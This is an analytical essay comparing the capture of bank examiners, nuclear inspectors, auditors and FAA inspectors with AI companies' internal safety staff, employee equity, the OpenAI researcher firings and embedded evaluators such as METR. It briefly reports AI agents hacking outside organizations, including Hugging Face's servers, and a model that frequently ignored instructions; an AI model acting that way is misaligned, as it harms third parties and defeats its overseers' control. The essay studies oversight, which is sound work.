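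### The New York Fed's teams inside the banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks and keeps a team of examiners at each. In 2009, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to work out with eight senior officials why it had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim's report was confidential, but a commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis made it public in 2011. The report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. One supervisor told Beim's team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to the news organization ProPublica, senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

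If capture can set in within three weeks, moving examiners every few years is far too late to prevent it. But the remark is one supervisor's impression, and it does not describe what the supervisor saw.

Beim distinguished two forms of regulatory capture in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of David O. Beim*, 2014). In the strong form, a regulator gives companies something they want, such as protection from competitors. In the weak form, it fails to enforce rules that companies dislike. His team had found a great deal of the weak form but no evidence that the New York Fed put banks' interests ahead of the public's.

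Beim gave three main reasons for the examiners' timidity: they get ahead by agreeing with their superiors, many hope for a better-paid job at a bank, and they depend on bankers to explain what the figures mean. Banks must hand over any data an examiner asks for, but in Beim's experience a hostile examiner gets the facts and little else. As a banker around 1980, he spent hours explaining swaps, then a new kind of contract, to a New York Fed team that still left with only an elementary understanding. None of these reasons involves affection, though Beim also told ProPublica that people naturally want to stay on good terms with those they see every day.

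After Beim's report, the New York Fed placed more specialists inside the banks. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of compliance experience, who joined in October 2011 and was stationed at Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed fired her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014.

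One dispute in the recordings concerned a deal in January 2012. Goldman agreed to hold some shares for the Spanish bank Santander for a few years, for a fee, which reduced the capital Santander needed to meet a European requirement. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, disliked the deal, but he told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in". The next day, as the team prepared to meet Goldman's executives, he called the deal "legal but shady" and said he wanted to keep them nervous. After the meeting, another examiner worried that pushing too hard would discourage the bank from volunteering information. This supports Beim's point about information, although Goldman was legally obliged to answer examiners' questions.

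The other dispute was about Segarra's finding that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Specialists assigned to other banks agreed with her, according to Segarra and another examiner who was present. Silva disagreed because he had found a section on conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct. He repeatedly urged her to say the bank had a policy that needed improvement. She refused, and he fired her a week later. Two compliance experts whom ProPublica consulted thought the code fell short of the guidance.

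The New York Fed (2014) replied that it had fired Segarra entirely for poor performance and that the facts did not support her claims. It added that she had never worked as an examiner and had demanded $7 million to settle her lawsuit. A judge dismissed the suit because her complaint did not fit the law she had sued under, without ruling on whether she was right. Dudley told senators that the public had heard roughly ten minutes of the 46 hours of recordings and could not know whether those minutes were typical.

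Long closeness to Goldman does not explain this case well. Silva had worked at the New York Fed since 1992 but was new to bank supervision, and in the recordings he describes his disappointment that Goldman's executives had balked at helping to rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. His own institution held him back over Santander. ProPublica later reported that a senior Fed committee had overruled Segarra's finding, so the team at Goldman did not make the final decision on that either. The Washington Times (2014) noted that Dudley had described a "lack of willingness to agree" with her. Pressure from above and the demand for consensus therefore explain more than closeness. Silva left in 2013 for the finance company GE Capital, and Beim asked how the possibility of such a job could not have been in the back of his mind. But that is a suspicion about motive, and Goldman was not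 the company that hired him.

A lack of resources, rather than familiarity, could explain a failure at another bank. In 2009, experts from across the Federal Reserve recommended a full examination of the JPMorgan Chase unit that later made the "London Whale" trades, which lost almost $6 billion in 2012, but the New York Fed did not carry it out. At a November 2014 hearing, published in the Senate Banking Committee's *Regulatory Capture* (2015), Dudley blamed a lack of resources, because the staff at JPMorgan were also running the first stress tests of whether banks could survive a severe downturn. He was defending his own institution, but the tests did take place then and would have taken up examiners' time.

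### Resident inspectors at Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s, and the program grew after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Residents work at the plant every day, attend its meetings, and read its reports of faulty equipment. In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a lining less than half an inch thick still contained the reactor's high-pressure water.

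Signs of the leak had accumulated for years. Rust and boric acid clogged radiation monitor filters and coated the air coolers, and a photograph taken in 2000 showed reddish deposits running down the lid. A 2004 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC inspectors knew of some of these signs but did not recognize their importance or fully pass the information on. The NRC regarded the plant's owner as a good performer, which meant fewer inspections and questions. The NRC's own task force also cited thin staffing in the region, where other troubled plants took up inspectors' time.

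The inspectors may have become habituated to the warning signs, because small coolant leaks were common at plants of this type and they were used to seeing the white crust the leaks leave. That would be familiarity with a kind of fault rather than with the plant's staff, and a newcomer trained at similar plants might have made the same mistake. The owner also admitted in 2006 that employees had made false statements to the NRC about the condition of the reactor lid, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

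In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year and inspect it for a type of crack that had appeared elsewhere. Senior officials at NRC headquarters let the plant run until mid-February 2002. The agency's inspector general concluded that they had acted largely to spare the owner expense, which the NRC's chairman disputed. These inquiries suggest that the resident inspectors failed mainly because they lacked knowledge and time, and that headquarters may have failed because it was concerned about the company's money.

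### Andersen's staff at Enron

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron from its formation in 1985 until its bankruptcy in December 2001. About a hundred Andersen employees worked at Enron's headquarters in Houston. David Duncan, the lead partner since 1997, was friendly with Enron's chief accounting officer, who had also worked at Andersen. Andersen had taken over much of Enron's internal auditing as well, so it was relying on checks by its own staff.

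Senior Andersen partners knew that Enron was a risky client when they met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep it. In their notes, they mentioned Enron's aggressive accounting and the conflict of interest of its chief financial officer, who ran partnerships that did business with the company. They also mentioned that Enron's fees, $52 million in 2000, could reach $100 million a year. They kept Enron as a client. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist who was not on the audit team, had objected to some of Enron's transactions. Andersen removed him from Enron matters in March 2001, after Enron complained. That November, Enron reduced its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million.

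Money is the best explanation. Not all the partners at the February meeting worked with Enron every day, but their firm stood to lose a large client. Closeness probably also worsened the judgment of Duncan's team, but we can't tell from the case how much, because the people friendliest with Enron's managers were also those whose careers depended most on the account. The five-year rotation limit that Congress adopted after the scandal would not have removed Duncan in time, since he could still have signed the accounts for all four years that Enron had to correct.

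### Limits on years and their price

The NRC lets a resident inspector stay at one plant for at most seven years, to protect the inspector's objectivity. Regional specialists also inspect each plant, so the NRC doesn't rely on the resident's judgment alone. New York Fed examiners must move to another bank after three to five years. Dudley told the senators that the New York Fed "continues" this rule, which suggests that it already existed when Beim's team found so much deference. Rotation may still have helped, since nobody knows how deferential the examiners would have been without it.

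The inspector general asked the FAA to rotate its supervisory inspectors, and the FAA refused. It thought it impractical to make inspectors and their families move regularly, and estimated the cost of moving a third of them each year:

| Who would rotate every three years | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Principal inspectors | $12 million |
| Principal inspectors and managers | $27 million |
| All flight inspectors | $129.3 million |

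The FAA called such costs exorbitant, but the smallest figure is close to the fine of more than $10 million it proposed for Southwest alone. The inspector general suggested a cheaper alternative, in which reviewers would look for offices that had grown too close to an airline and reassign only the inspectors in those offices.

The FAA did accept several safeguards that don't involve moving anyone. An office manager would have to sign off on an airline's voluntary report, a decision previously left to one inspector, and former inspectors would have to wait two years before representing an airline they had inspected. A separate team of outside experts reviewed the FAA for 120 days. Its members write in AeroSafety World (2008) that the subjects of their 13 recommendations included the agency's culture and the role of inspectors.

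The New York Fed now requires examiners to spend more time at its own headquarters, and it compares banks so each team can see how its bank differs from the rest. Major decisions go to a committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve, on which the New York Fed has 3 of 16 seats. The committee limits what a captured team can do, but it can also override a local examiner who is right. Beim thought centralizing authority in Washington was a mistake.

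GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) that the Federal Reserve Board had not finished its system for managing agency-wide risks, including capture. GAO later concluded that another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, took too narrow an approach to the risk of capture.

### What local staff caught

At Southwest, local inspectors raised the alarm. One raised concerns about the airline's compliance with safety orders as early as 2003, and from 2006 he urged the FAA to review the airline's whole system. The FAA began that review only after the 2007 violation became public. By then he had been concerned about the airline for at least four years, so long service had not made him lenient. If the FAA had rotated all inspectors every three years, he might have been gone before the planes missed their checks. The inspector general's proposal,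 which covered only supervisors, would have left him in place.

After he persisted, someone complained about him anonymously, and the FAA took him off oversight duties for five months. The supervisor said a Southwest representative had submitted the complaint, which nobody ever substantiated. At Northwest Airlines, the FAA likewise moved an experienced inspector to office work after the airline complained, although some of his safety concerns were valid. Airlines may therefore be able to get rid of strict inspectors while lenient ones stay. This selection effect can make an office more lenient even if none of its inspectors changes.

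These inspectors, Segarra and Bass all noticed a problem, judged it serious and reported it. The failure came afterward, when someone senior had to act on the report. Rotating reviewers doesn't fix that, and a newcomer with no allies may be easier to overrule than a veteran. Independent channels would help more. The inspector general recommended an office that would investigate employees' safety concerns and report directly to the head of the FAA or the deputy. The FAA instead offered an internal reporting system, which the inspector general called unacceptable.

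### Why four failures cannot measure closeness

Inquiries examine places where something went wrong. Every American nuclear plant has resident inspectors, so any plant that has a serious failure will have had them, whether they help or harm. To learn whether closeness matters, an investigator would need to compare how long residents had served at Davis-Besse with how long they had served at plants without corroded lids. The medical device study, which covered thousands of inspections, could make that kind of comparison.

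Successes rarely become public. If a resident inspector persuades a plant to replace a valve before it fails, the result is an entry in a routine inspection report. Bank supervision is confidential by law, so even a major success may stay secret. Several inquiries can also examine the same failure. The Center for Public Integrity notes that the inspector general, the US Office of Special Counsel and a House committee all found relationships between the FAA and airlines troubling. Their agreement makes the facts about Southwest more certain, but it isn't evidence that Southwest was typical.

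Inquiries also focus more on character. A supervisor who lets unsafe planes fly is easier to describe than 21 overdue inspections, and secret recordings attract more attention than a staffing table. Witnesses are also a selected group. ProPublica approached four colleagues from the Goldman team, and only one replied, declining to comment. The account of the team's motives therefore comes mostly from a dismissed member.

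An investigator's task can also shape the conclusion. Dudley asked Beim for changes to the New York Fed's procedures or culture, and Beim found a culture problem. The inspector general, who audits management controls, blamed missing controls. Both may be right, but an investigator with a different task might have given more weight to other causes, such as pay or staff numbers.

Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. Investigators at Davis-Besse knew about the hole when they read the old reports of clogged filters, while the inspectors had read those reports among many others about faults that led to nothing serious. A fairer test would give experienced inspectors the plant's records up to 2001, mixed with those of sound plants, without telling them which plant had the hole. If they also missed the warning signs, closeness to the plant would be an unlikely reason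 that the resident inspectors missed them.

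## Shared mission, equity and technical kinship among AI companies' own safety staff

Internal safety staff at an AI company work for the company, unlike the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse and the examiners at Goldman Sachs, who worked for regulators. They test new models for dangerous abilities, judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and advise managers on whether to release the models. Accountants' rules would treat them as in-house reviewers, who must be objective but need not be independent. We lack direct measurements of whether their judgment softens, so most of what we can infer comes from research on other reviewers and from what safety staff have done in public.

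Long acquaintance is probably not the main tie between AI companies' safety staff and their employers. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). At least four in five of its employees had been there for less than two years, while an American audit partner may stay with a client for five. But belief in the company's mission, a stake in its share price and a shared background with the people who build the models can all tie employees to the company from their first day.

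### Believing that the company has to lead

Some people at AI companies think that someone will build dangerously powerful AI regardless, and that the world will be safer if a careful company gets there first. If so, a finding that delays a release may reduce safety as well as revenue, because a less careful rival could take the lead. Suppose a new model carries out a cyberattack in three of a hundred tests, and nobody knows whether three is too many. A reviewer who shares the belief can pass the model and think it the responsible choice. An auditor who accepts a doubtful figure can't as easily believe that doing so helps investors.

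Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's strategy in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticized the company. The newsletter thezvi reprinted the reply. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows the industry how to build AI responsibly, and argues that it works far better if the company is at the frontier. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, described the same belief as a critic. In *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Yeniçağ's Turkish translation of his posts, he says that Anthropic staff understand the risks well but think they must build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. He thinks many people at OpenAI, where he had worked before, never took the risks to heart.

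The nearest measured evidence is the research on client identification. Bauer, for example, found that auditors deferred more to an unfamiliar client if they shared its values. Safety staff may identify much more strongly with their employer, since some choose it for its values. Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for caution, according to *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a report by the Polish radio station RMF24.

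However, a safety mission includes preventing disasters as well as staying ahead of competitors, and an employee who thinks mostly about disasters has a strong reason to be strict. In Burt and Libby's study, internal auditors' strictness depended partly on what the experimenters had reminded them of. A safety reviewer might likewise be stricter after a meeting about bioweapons than after one about a competitor's launch.

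Calvin's complaints include a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outside organizations. Anthropic wrote that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. We would expect softened judgment to favor the kinder reading of ambiguous facts. But nobody has shown that safety staff drafted the letter, and a company with no mission might have chosen the same words to protect itself. Amodei accepts that it could have been handled better.

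On the other side, Amodei points out that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thinks the delay lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. He also describes filters against biological weapons that block so much harmless work that biologists joke about them. thezvi agrees that Anthropic's safety measures have set it back, but argues that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act as it did.

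Calvin also complains that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. An employee who passes a model under the looser policy may be judging as strictly as ever, but outsiders who see only the release could easily mistake the change in policy for a more lenient reviewer.

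People who believe in the mission can still see the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, publicly agreed with Coxon the day after Coxon resigned. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Few auditors speak so bluntly about a client. But no release depends on Hubinger's estimate, and someone can be very worried about AI in general and still find reasons to approve a particular model.

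### Shares, options and a listing date

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares and options. An option is a right to buy a share at a price set when it is granted, so it gains value as the share price rises. Options usually vest, meaning employees earn them gradually by staying. A safety reviewer whose finding delays an important model may therefore lower the value of their own holdings, and one who falls out with managers and leaves gives up whatever has not vested. The accountants' code would class this as self-interest, not familiarity, and it bars outside auditors from owning shares in a client.

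The nearest comparison is with audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditors, and who at some companies receive options. *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements* (Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson, 2008) compared 153 companies that had restated their accounts with 153 similar companies that had not. Restatements were more likely where committee members had received short-term option grants. The results contradicted the researchers' prediction that long-term pay would make restatements less likely, as it would if directors who had to wait for their money worked harder to prevent errors that might come to light later.

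This is an association, and companies choose how to pay their directors. A fast-growing company under pressure to impress investors might both grant options and misstate its accounts, even if its committee is as strict as others.

Internal auditors resemble safety staff more closely, since they are also employees. *Does Incentive-Based Compensation for Chief Internal Auditors Impact Objectivity?* combines survey answers with public data on what companies paid their outside auditors. Outside audits cost more where internal audit pay depended on the company's performance, especially if it came as stock or options rather than cash bonuses. The researchers think outside auditors see such pay as a threat to objectivity, so they rely less on the internal auditors and do more checking themselves. The study suggests that outside auditors trusted these internal auditors less, but it doesn't show that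 the internal auditors had been lenient.

Internal auditors see less of a problem. In a North American survey of 1,600 of them, about half of the chief audit executives and 39% of audit staff received bonuses based on profit or revenue, according to FM magazine's *Internal auditors’ job satisfaction higher with incentive pay, survey finds* (2014). Those who received such bonuses reported more loyalty to their organizations and no loss of objectivity. This is weak reassurance, because the agents in Pittsburgh also noticed little of their own bias. The extra loyalty could itself make an auditor more lenient.

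The sums at AI companies are much larger than most internal auditors ever see. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on October 26, 2026, and had to disclose how much more its outstanding options were worth than their holders would pay to exercise them. The June figures come from IBTimes UK and the September figures from VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, which carries a Reuters report.

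| Anthropic's outstanding options | June 30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper gain on all options | $98.2 billion | $119 billion |
| Part already vested | $50.1 billion | $73 billion |
| Average price holders would pay per share | $2.89 | $2.91 |

The unvested part was worth about $46 billion in September, a rough measure of what employees as a group stood to lose by leaving. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 after selling at $83 each. In April, the company had let current and former employees, among others, sell shares at $25.91. Shares kept since the April sale had more than tripled in value in seven months, a gain that depended on nothing going badly wrong before the listing.

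Anthropic staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and another 35% after the company's results for 2026. Most existing holders must otherwise wait up to 180 days to sell, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Much of the staff's wealth will therefore depend on the share price into 2027. A hypothetical employee who still holds 100,000 shares would lose $830,000 if the price fell by 10% from $83.

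The filing does not break down holdings by employee, so the disclosures don't show how individual holdings relate to judgment. Outside firms have estimated how many employees became millionaires, but Reuters could not verify their models. Some founders' holdings are public, including those of founders whose research bears on safety. Christopher Olah, who studies how neural networks work internally, has about 242.9 million shares, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares*. At the offer price, they were worth about $20 billion. The founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, though the pledges are not binding. Giving the money away would weaken the personal motive, but a founder who cares about the causes would still want the shares to be worth more.

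The five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board, have no financial stake in the company, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But they are further from the test results than the staff who write the assessments, and would have to rely on those staff.

Equity could also make a reviewer stricter. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than it could insure, which gives shareholders good reason to prevent one. The incentive is weaker for dangers that appear years later, after employees have sold, or that nobody could trace to the company. It also fails in the worst case, because the share price contains no extra penalty for AI killing everyone. As thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically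 in that outcome.

Money and mission are hard to tell apart as motives because they lead to the same decision. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core plan is to use its AI systems to speed up their own improvement, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An employee who believes this has both a financial and a moral reason to want the next model out on time. OpenAI's case is similar. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which may list as early as 2027, told investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra.

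Equity once affected what former employees could say, too. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company dropped the terms from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from the promise. Such terms can keep the harshest critics from being heard, though they don't soften anyone's judgment. By September 2026, OpenAI employees were criticizing the company openly on social media. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, wrote that he was quite unhappy with much of what it did and very happy to be allowed to say so. *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, in The Straits Times, quotes his post and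 reports that he was dismissed three weeks after writing it.

### The same training, friends and job market

People who build advanced models and those who assess them often learned the same methods, use the same tools, write papers together and apply for the same jobs. A safety researcher may therefore consider an odd result normal because everyone in the field does, and a harsh finding may be about the work of a friend or future colleague.

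Studies of financial analysts found that school ties mostly gave them better information, but that some credit analysts inflated the ratings of companies that later hired them. If safety staff behave similarly, a shared background will mostly help them notice problems, and the greater risk will be in reviewing a team they hope to join.

Such moves happen inside a single company. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the head of its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare applications team, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Nobody has suggested that either man went easy on a model to get his next post. But safety and product work are part of the same career at OpenAI, as auditing and corporate finance were for the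 accountants who joined their clients.

Safety researchers also change companies. John Schulman, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and had moved to Thinking Machines, a newer company, by the following February. OpenAI's safety lead, Lilian Weng, also went to Thinking Machines. This mobility may make staff more willing to offend their employer, since they can quickly find another job, but it may also make them reluctant to criticize rivals they might soon work for.

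OpenAI rotates the leaders of its Safety Advisory Group, the committee that oversees its safety governance, on one-year terms. A spokesperson said this would balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". The terms are much shorter than any limit in auditing. The prospect of a successor might discourage a chair from being lenient, as it did the loan officers in Argentina. But a new chair from within the company probably has the same employer, equity and friends as the last one.

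Friendships outside the company can have the opposite effect. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper that urged companies to preserve their ability to read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works. Their co-authors included leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A researcher who has made a promise in front of the whole field may find it embarrassing to break it for one employer. A strong professional identity seems to have protected Bamber and Iyer's auditors in a similar way.

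### Assessing one's own safeguards

Safety staff often design the protections that they later assess. An engineer who spent six months on a filter against bioweapons questions will find it hard to conclude that the filter doesn't work. The accountants' code calls this a self-review threat. It doesn't require closeness to anyone, and could lead even a recently hired engineer who owns no shares and dislikes the rest of the team to judge the filter too favorably.

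In an accounting experiment, *The Impact of Internal Auditor Compensation and Role*, Dezoort, Houston and Peters (2001) treat consulting work and eligibility for incentive pay as two separate reasons internal auditors might bias their evaluations. Consulting can leave auditors checking their own advice.

Self-review should make people lenient toward what they built, while familiarity should make them lenient toward what their friends built too. A company could look for this difference by comparing how employees rate their own safeguards, those of close colleagues and those of a team they have never met. The two biases also need different remedies. Having another employee assess the filter would deal with self-review, but that person would still share the company's mission and hold its shares. Bringing in an outsider for a year would do little about self-review if the outsider began by rebuilding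 the filter, since they would then be judging their own work.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers, whom press reports identified as Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, make a limited inquiry and named Korbak to the team working with it. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then of the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help analyze the logs. Balesni and Korbak had meanwhile been arguing inside OpenAI against designs that would hide a model's reasoning.

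On September 1, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages in some of their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published, and that the decision to fire them had nothing to do with raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which the research leaders also promised to continue working with outside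 safety organizations. OpenAI has not published the details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It told the *Journal* that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak, whose job was to communicate with METR, says a manager told him the problem was how he did so, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term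 interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell why the three were fired without evidence that OpenAI has kept private. A company can have a good reason to protect its designs and also be glad to lose its critics. The three had been outspoken for months before the investigation, and OpenAI says it championed their voices. Their views alone did not get them fired at first, though the company may have become less tolerant after The Information's story.

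The effect on the dismissed researchers' colleagues depends less on who is right. If staff don't know which conversations are allowed, the safest course is to have fewer of them. Korbak said former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties and to raise concerns, and Wang feared that employees would not tell auditors what was really going on. Such fear would make staff less likely to report a problem, even if they thought it just as serious. The evidence for this effect so far comes from the dismissed researchers, who have an interest in the claim.

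### Resignations, a staff letter and a shelved model

In July 2026, staff at several large AI developers, including Wang, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing only in September, after Coxon's resignation, so the signatories supported it before their employers did. *OpenAI firings* (Geo News, 2026) reports that David Robinson, a key figure on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, also resigned in late September and criticized the company in *The Atlantic* for "unimpeded optimism".

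Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He also criticized OpenAI, in which he still has equity. However, he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and not on safety. He said he feared Anthropic would compromise on safety to stay ahead but had not seen it do so. His resignation shows that the prospect of a fortune doesn't silence everyone, but his job didn't involve approving releases or reporting findings that he might have softened.

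These events are good evidence against the idea that everyone inside an AI company comes to think alike. They don't show how many reviewers have softened, or by how much, because those who leave may have softened least. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told TIME that she had been one of its most openly critical employees. If ten of the 30 strict members of a hypothetical 100-person safety team resign, the strict share falls from 30% to 22%. The team that approves the next model is then more lenient, even though nobody has changed their mind and the public has seen ten brave resignations.

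A quiet team is just as hard to interpret, because it may have had nothing to object to or may have stopped objecting. Staff whose shares have vested can also afford to resign, so departures might increase after a stock-market listing even if opinions stayed the same. And signing a letter about the whole industry takes less nerve than telling colleagues that their model isn't ready.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the decisions that safety staff make. In September 2026, the company canceled the planned release after its own tests found that the model was unreliable and frequently ignored instructions. Staff reported an unwelcome result about an expensive product and managers acted on it, so any softening of the staff's judgment was not enough to get the model released.

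But the decision came two months after the Hugging Face attack, while outsiders were watching, and a model that ignores instructions would also have disappointed customers. OpenAI had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to launch in its place that week. The test of softened judgment is how reviewers handle a doubtful result on a model that customers want and no one outside is watching, and a company that approves such a model has no reason to announce that anyone had doubts.

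## Outside evaluators placed inside AI companies since September 2026

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organization but works inside an AI company to assess it, with access to its systems and people. The evaluator could see how the company handles a doubtful test result that it has no reason to announce. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluation on September 12, 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

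Outsiders had tested both companies' models before, but with less access and less freedom. METR, for example, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning, but the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up, which METR (2026) disclosed at the top.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic explained its approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

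Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits to the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove only information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered.

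Anthropic believes evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. It defines independence as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. The ban on shares matches the accounting profession's rule for outside auditors, and it means METR's team does not have the largest financial tie that Anthropic's own safety staff have.

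Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Banks must by law give examiners any data they ask for, whereas Anthropic chose to admit METR and chose what to withhold. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, adds that large banks get teams of examiners whose members rotate. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. At the end of September, Anthropic had nearly 900 employees for each of the six. Beim also found deference among bank examiners, which makes them a mixed precedent.

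### Earning more access

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier examine a narrow topic and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions.

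Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, it also told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. Anthropic's tiers treat a long relationship as a qualification, although the accountants' code considers it a danger.

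An evaluator in the lowest tier must satisfy Anthropic before it can publish freely. This is sensible, since a company can't know at the outset whether an evaluator will protect its secrets. But Anthropic will judge the evaluator on its first reports, so a reviewer who hopes to move up has something to lose by being harsh early. This may not affect SecureBio at all, but someone reading a mild first review can't tell whether it did.

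### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on September 18, that Faculty would evaluate its models, try to break their safeguards and assess their alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. By mid-October, the partnership was at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR's.

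Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic, when it announced that it is paying Accenture, said pooled or government funding would be better. The company is therefore open about the conflict of interest but has not removed it. Under Anthropic's own test of independence, evaluators should not depend on it financially, though a firm of Accenture's size may be able to lose one customer without much harm.

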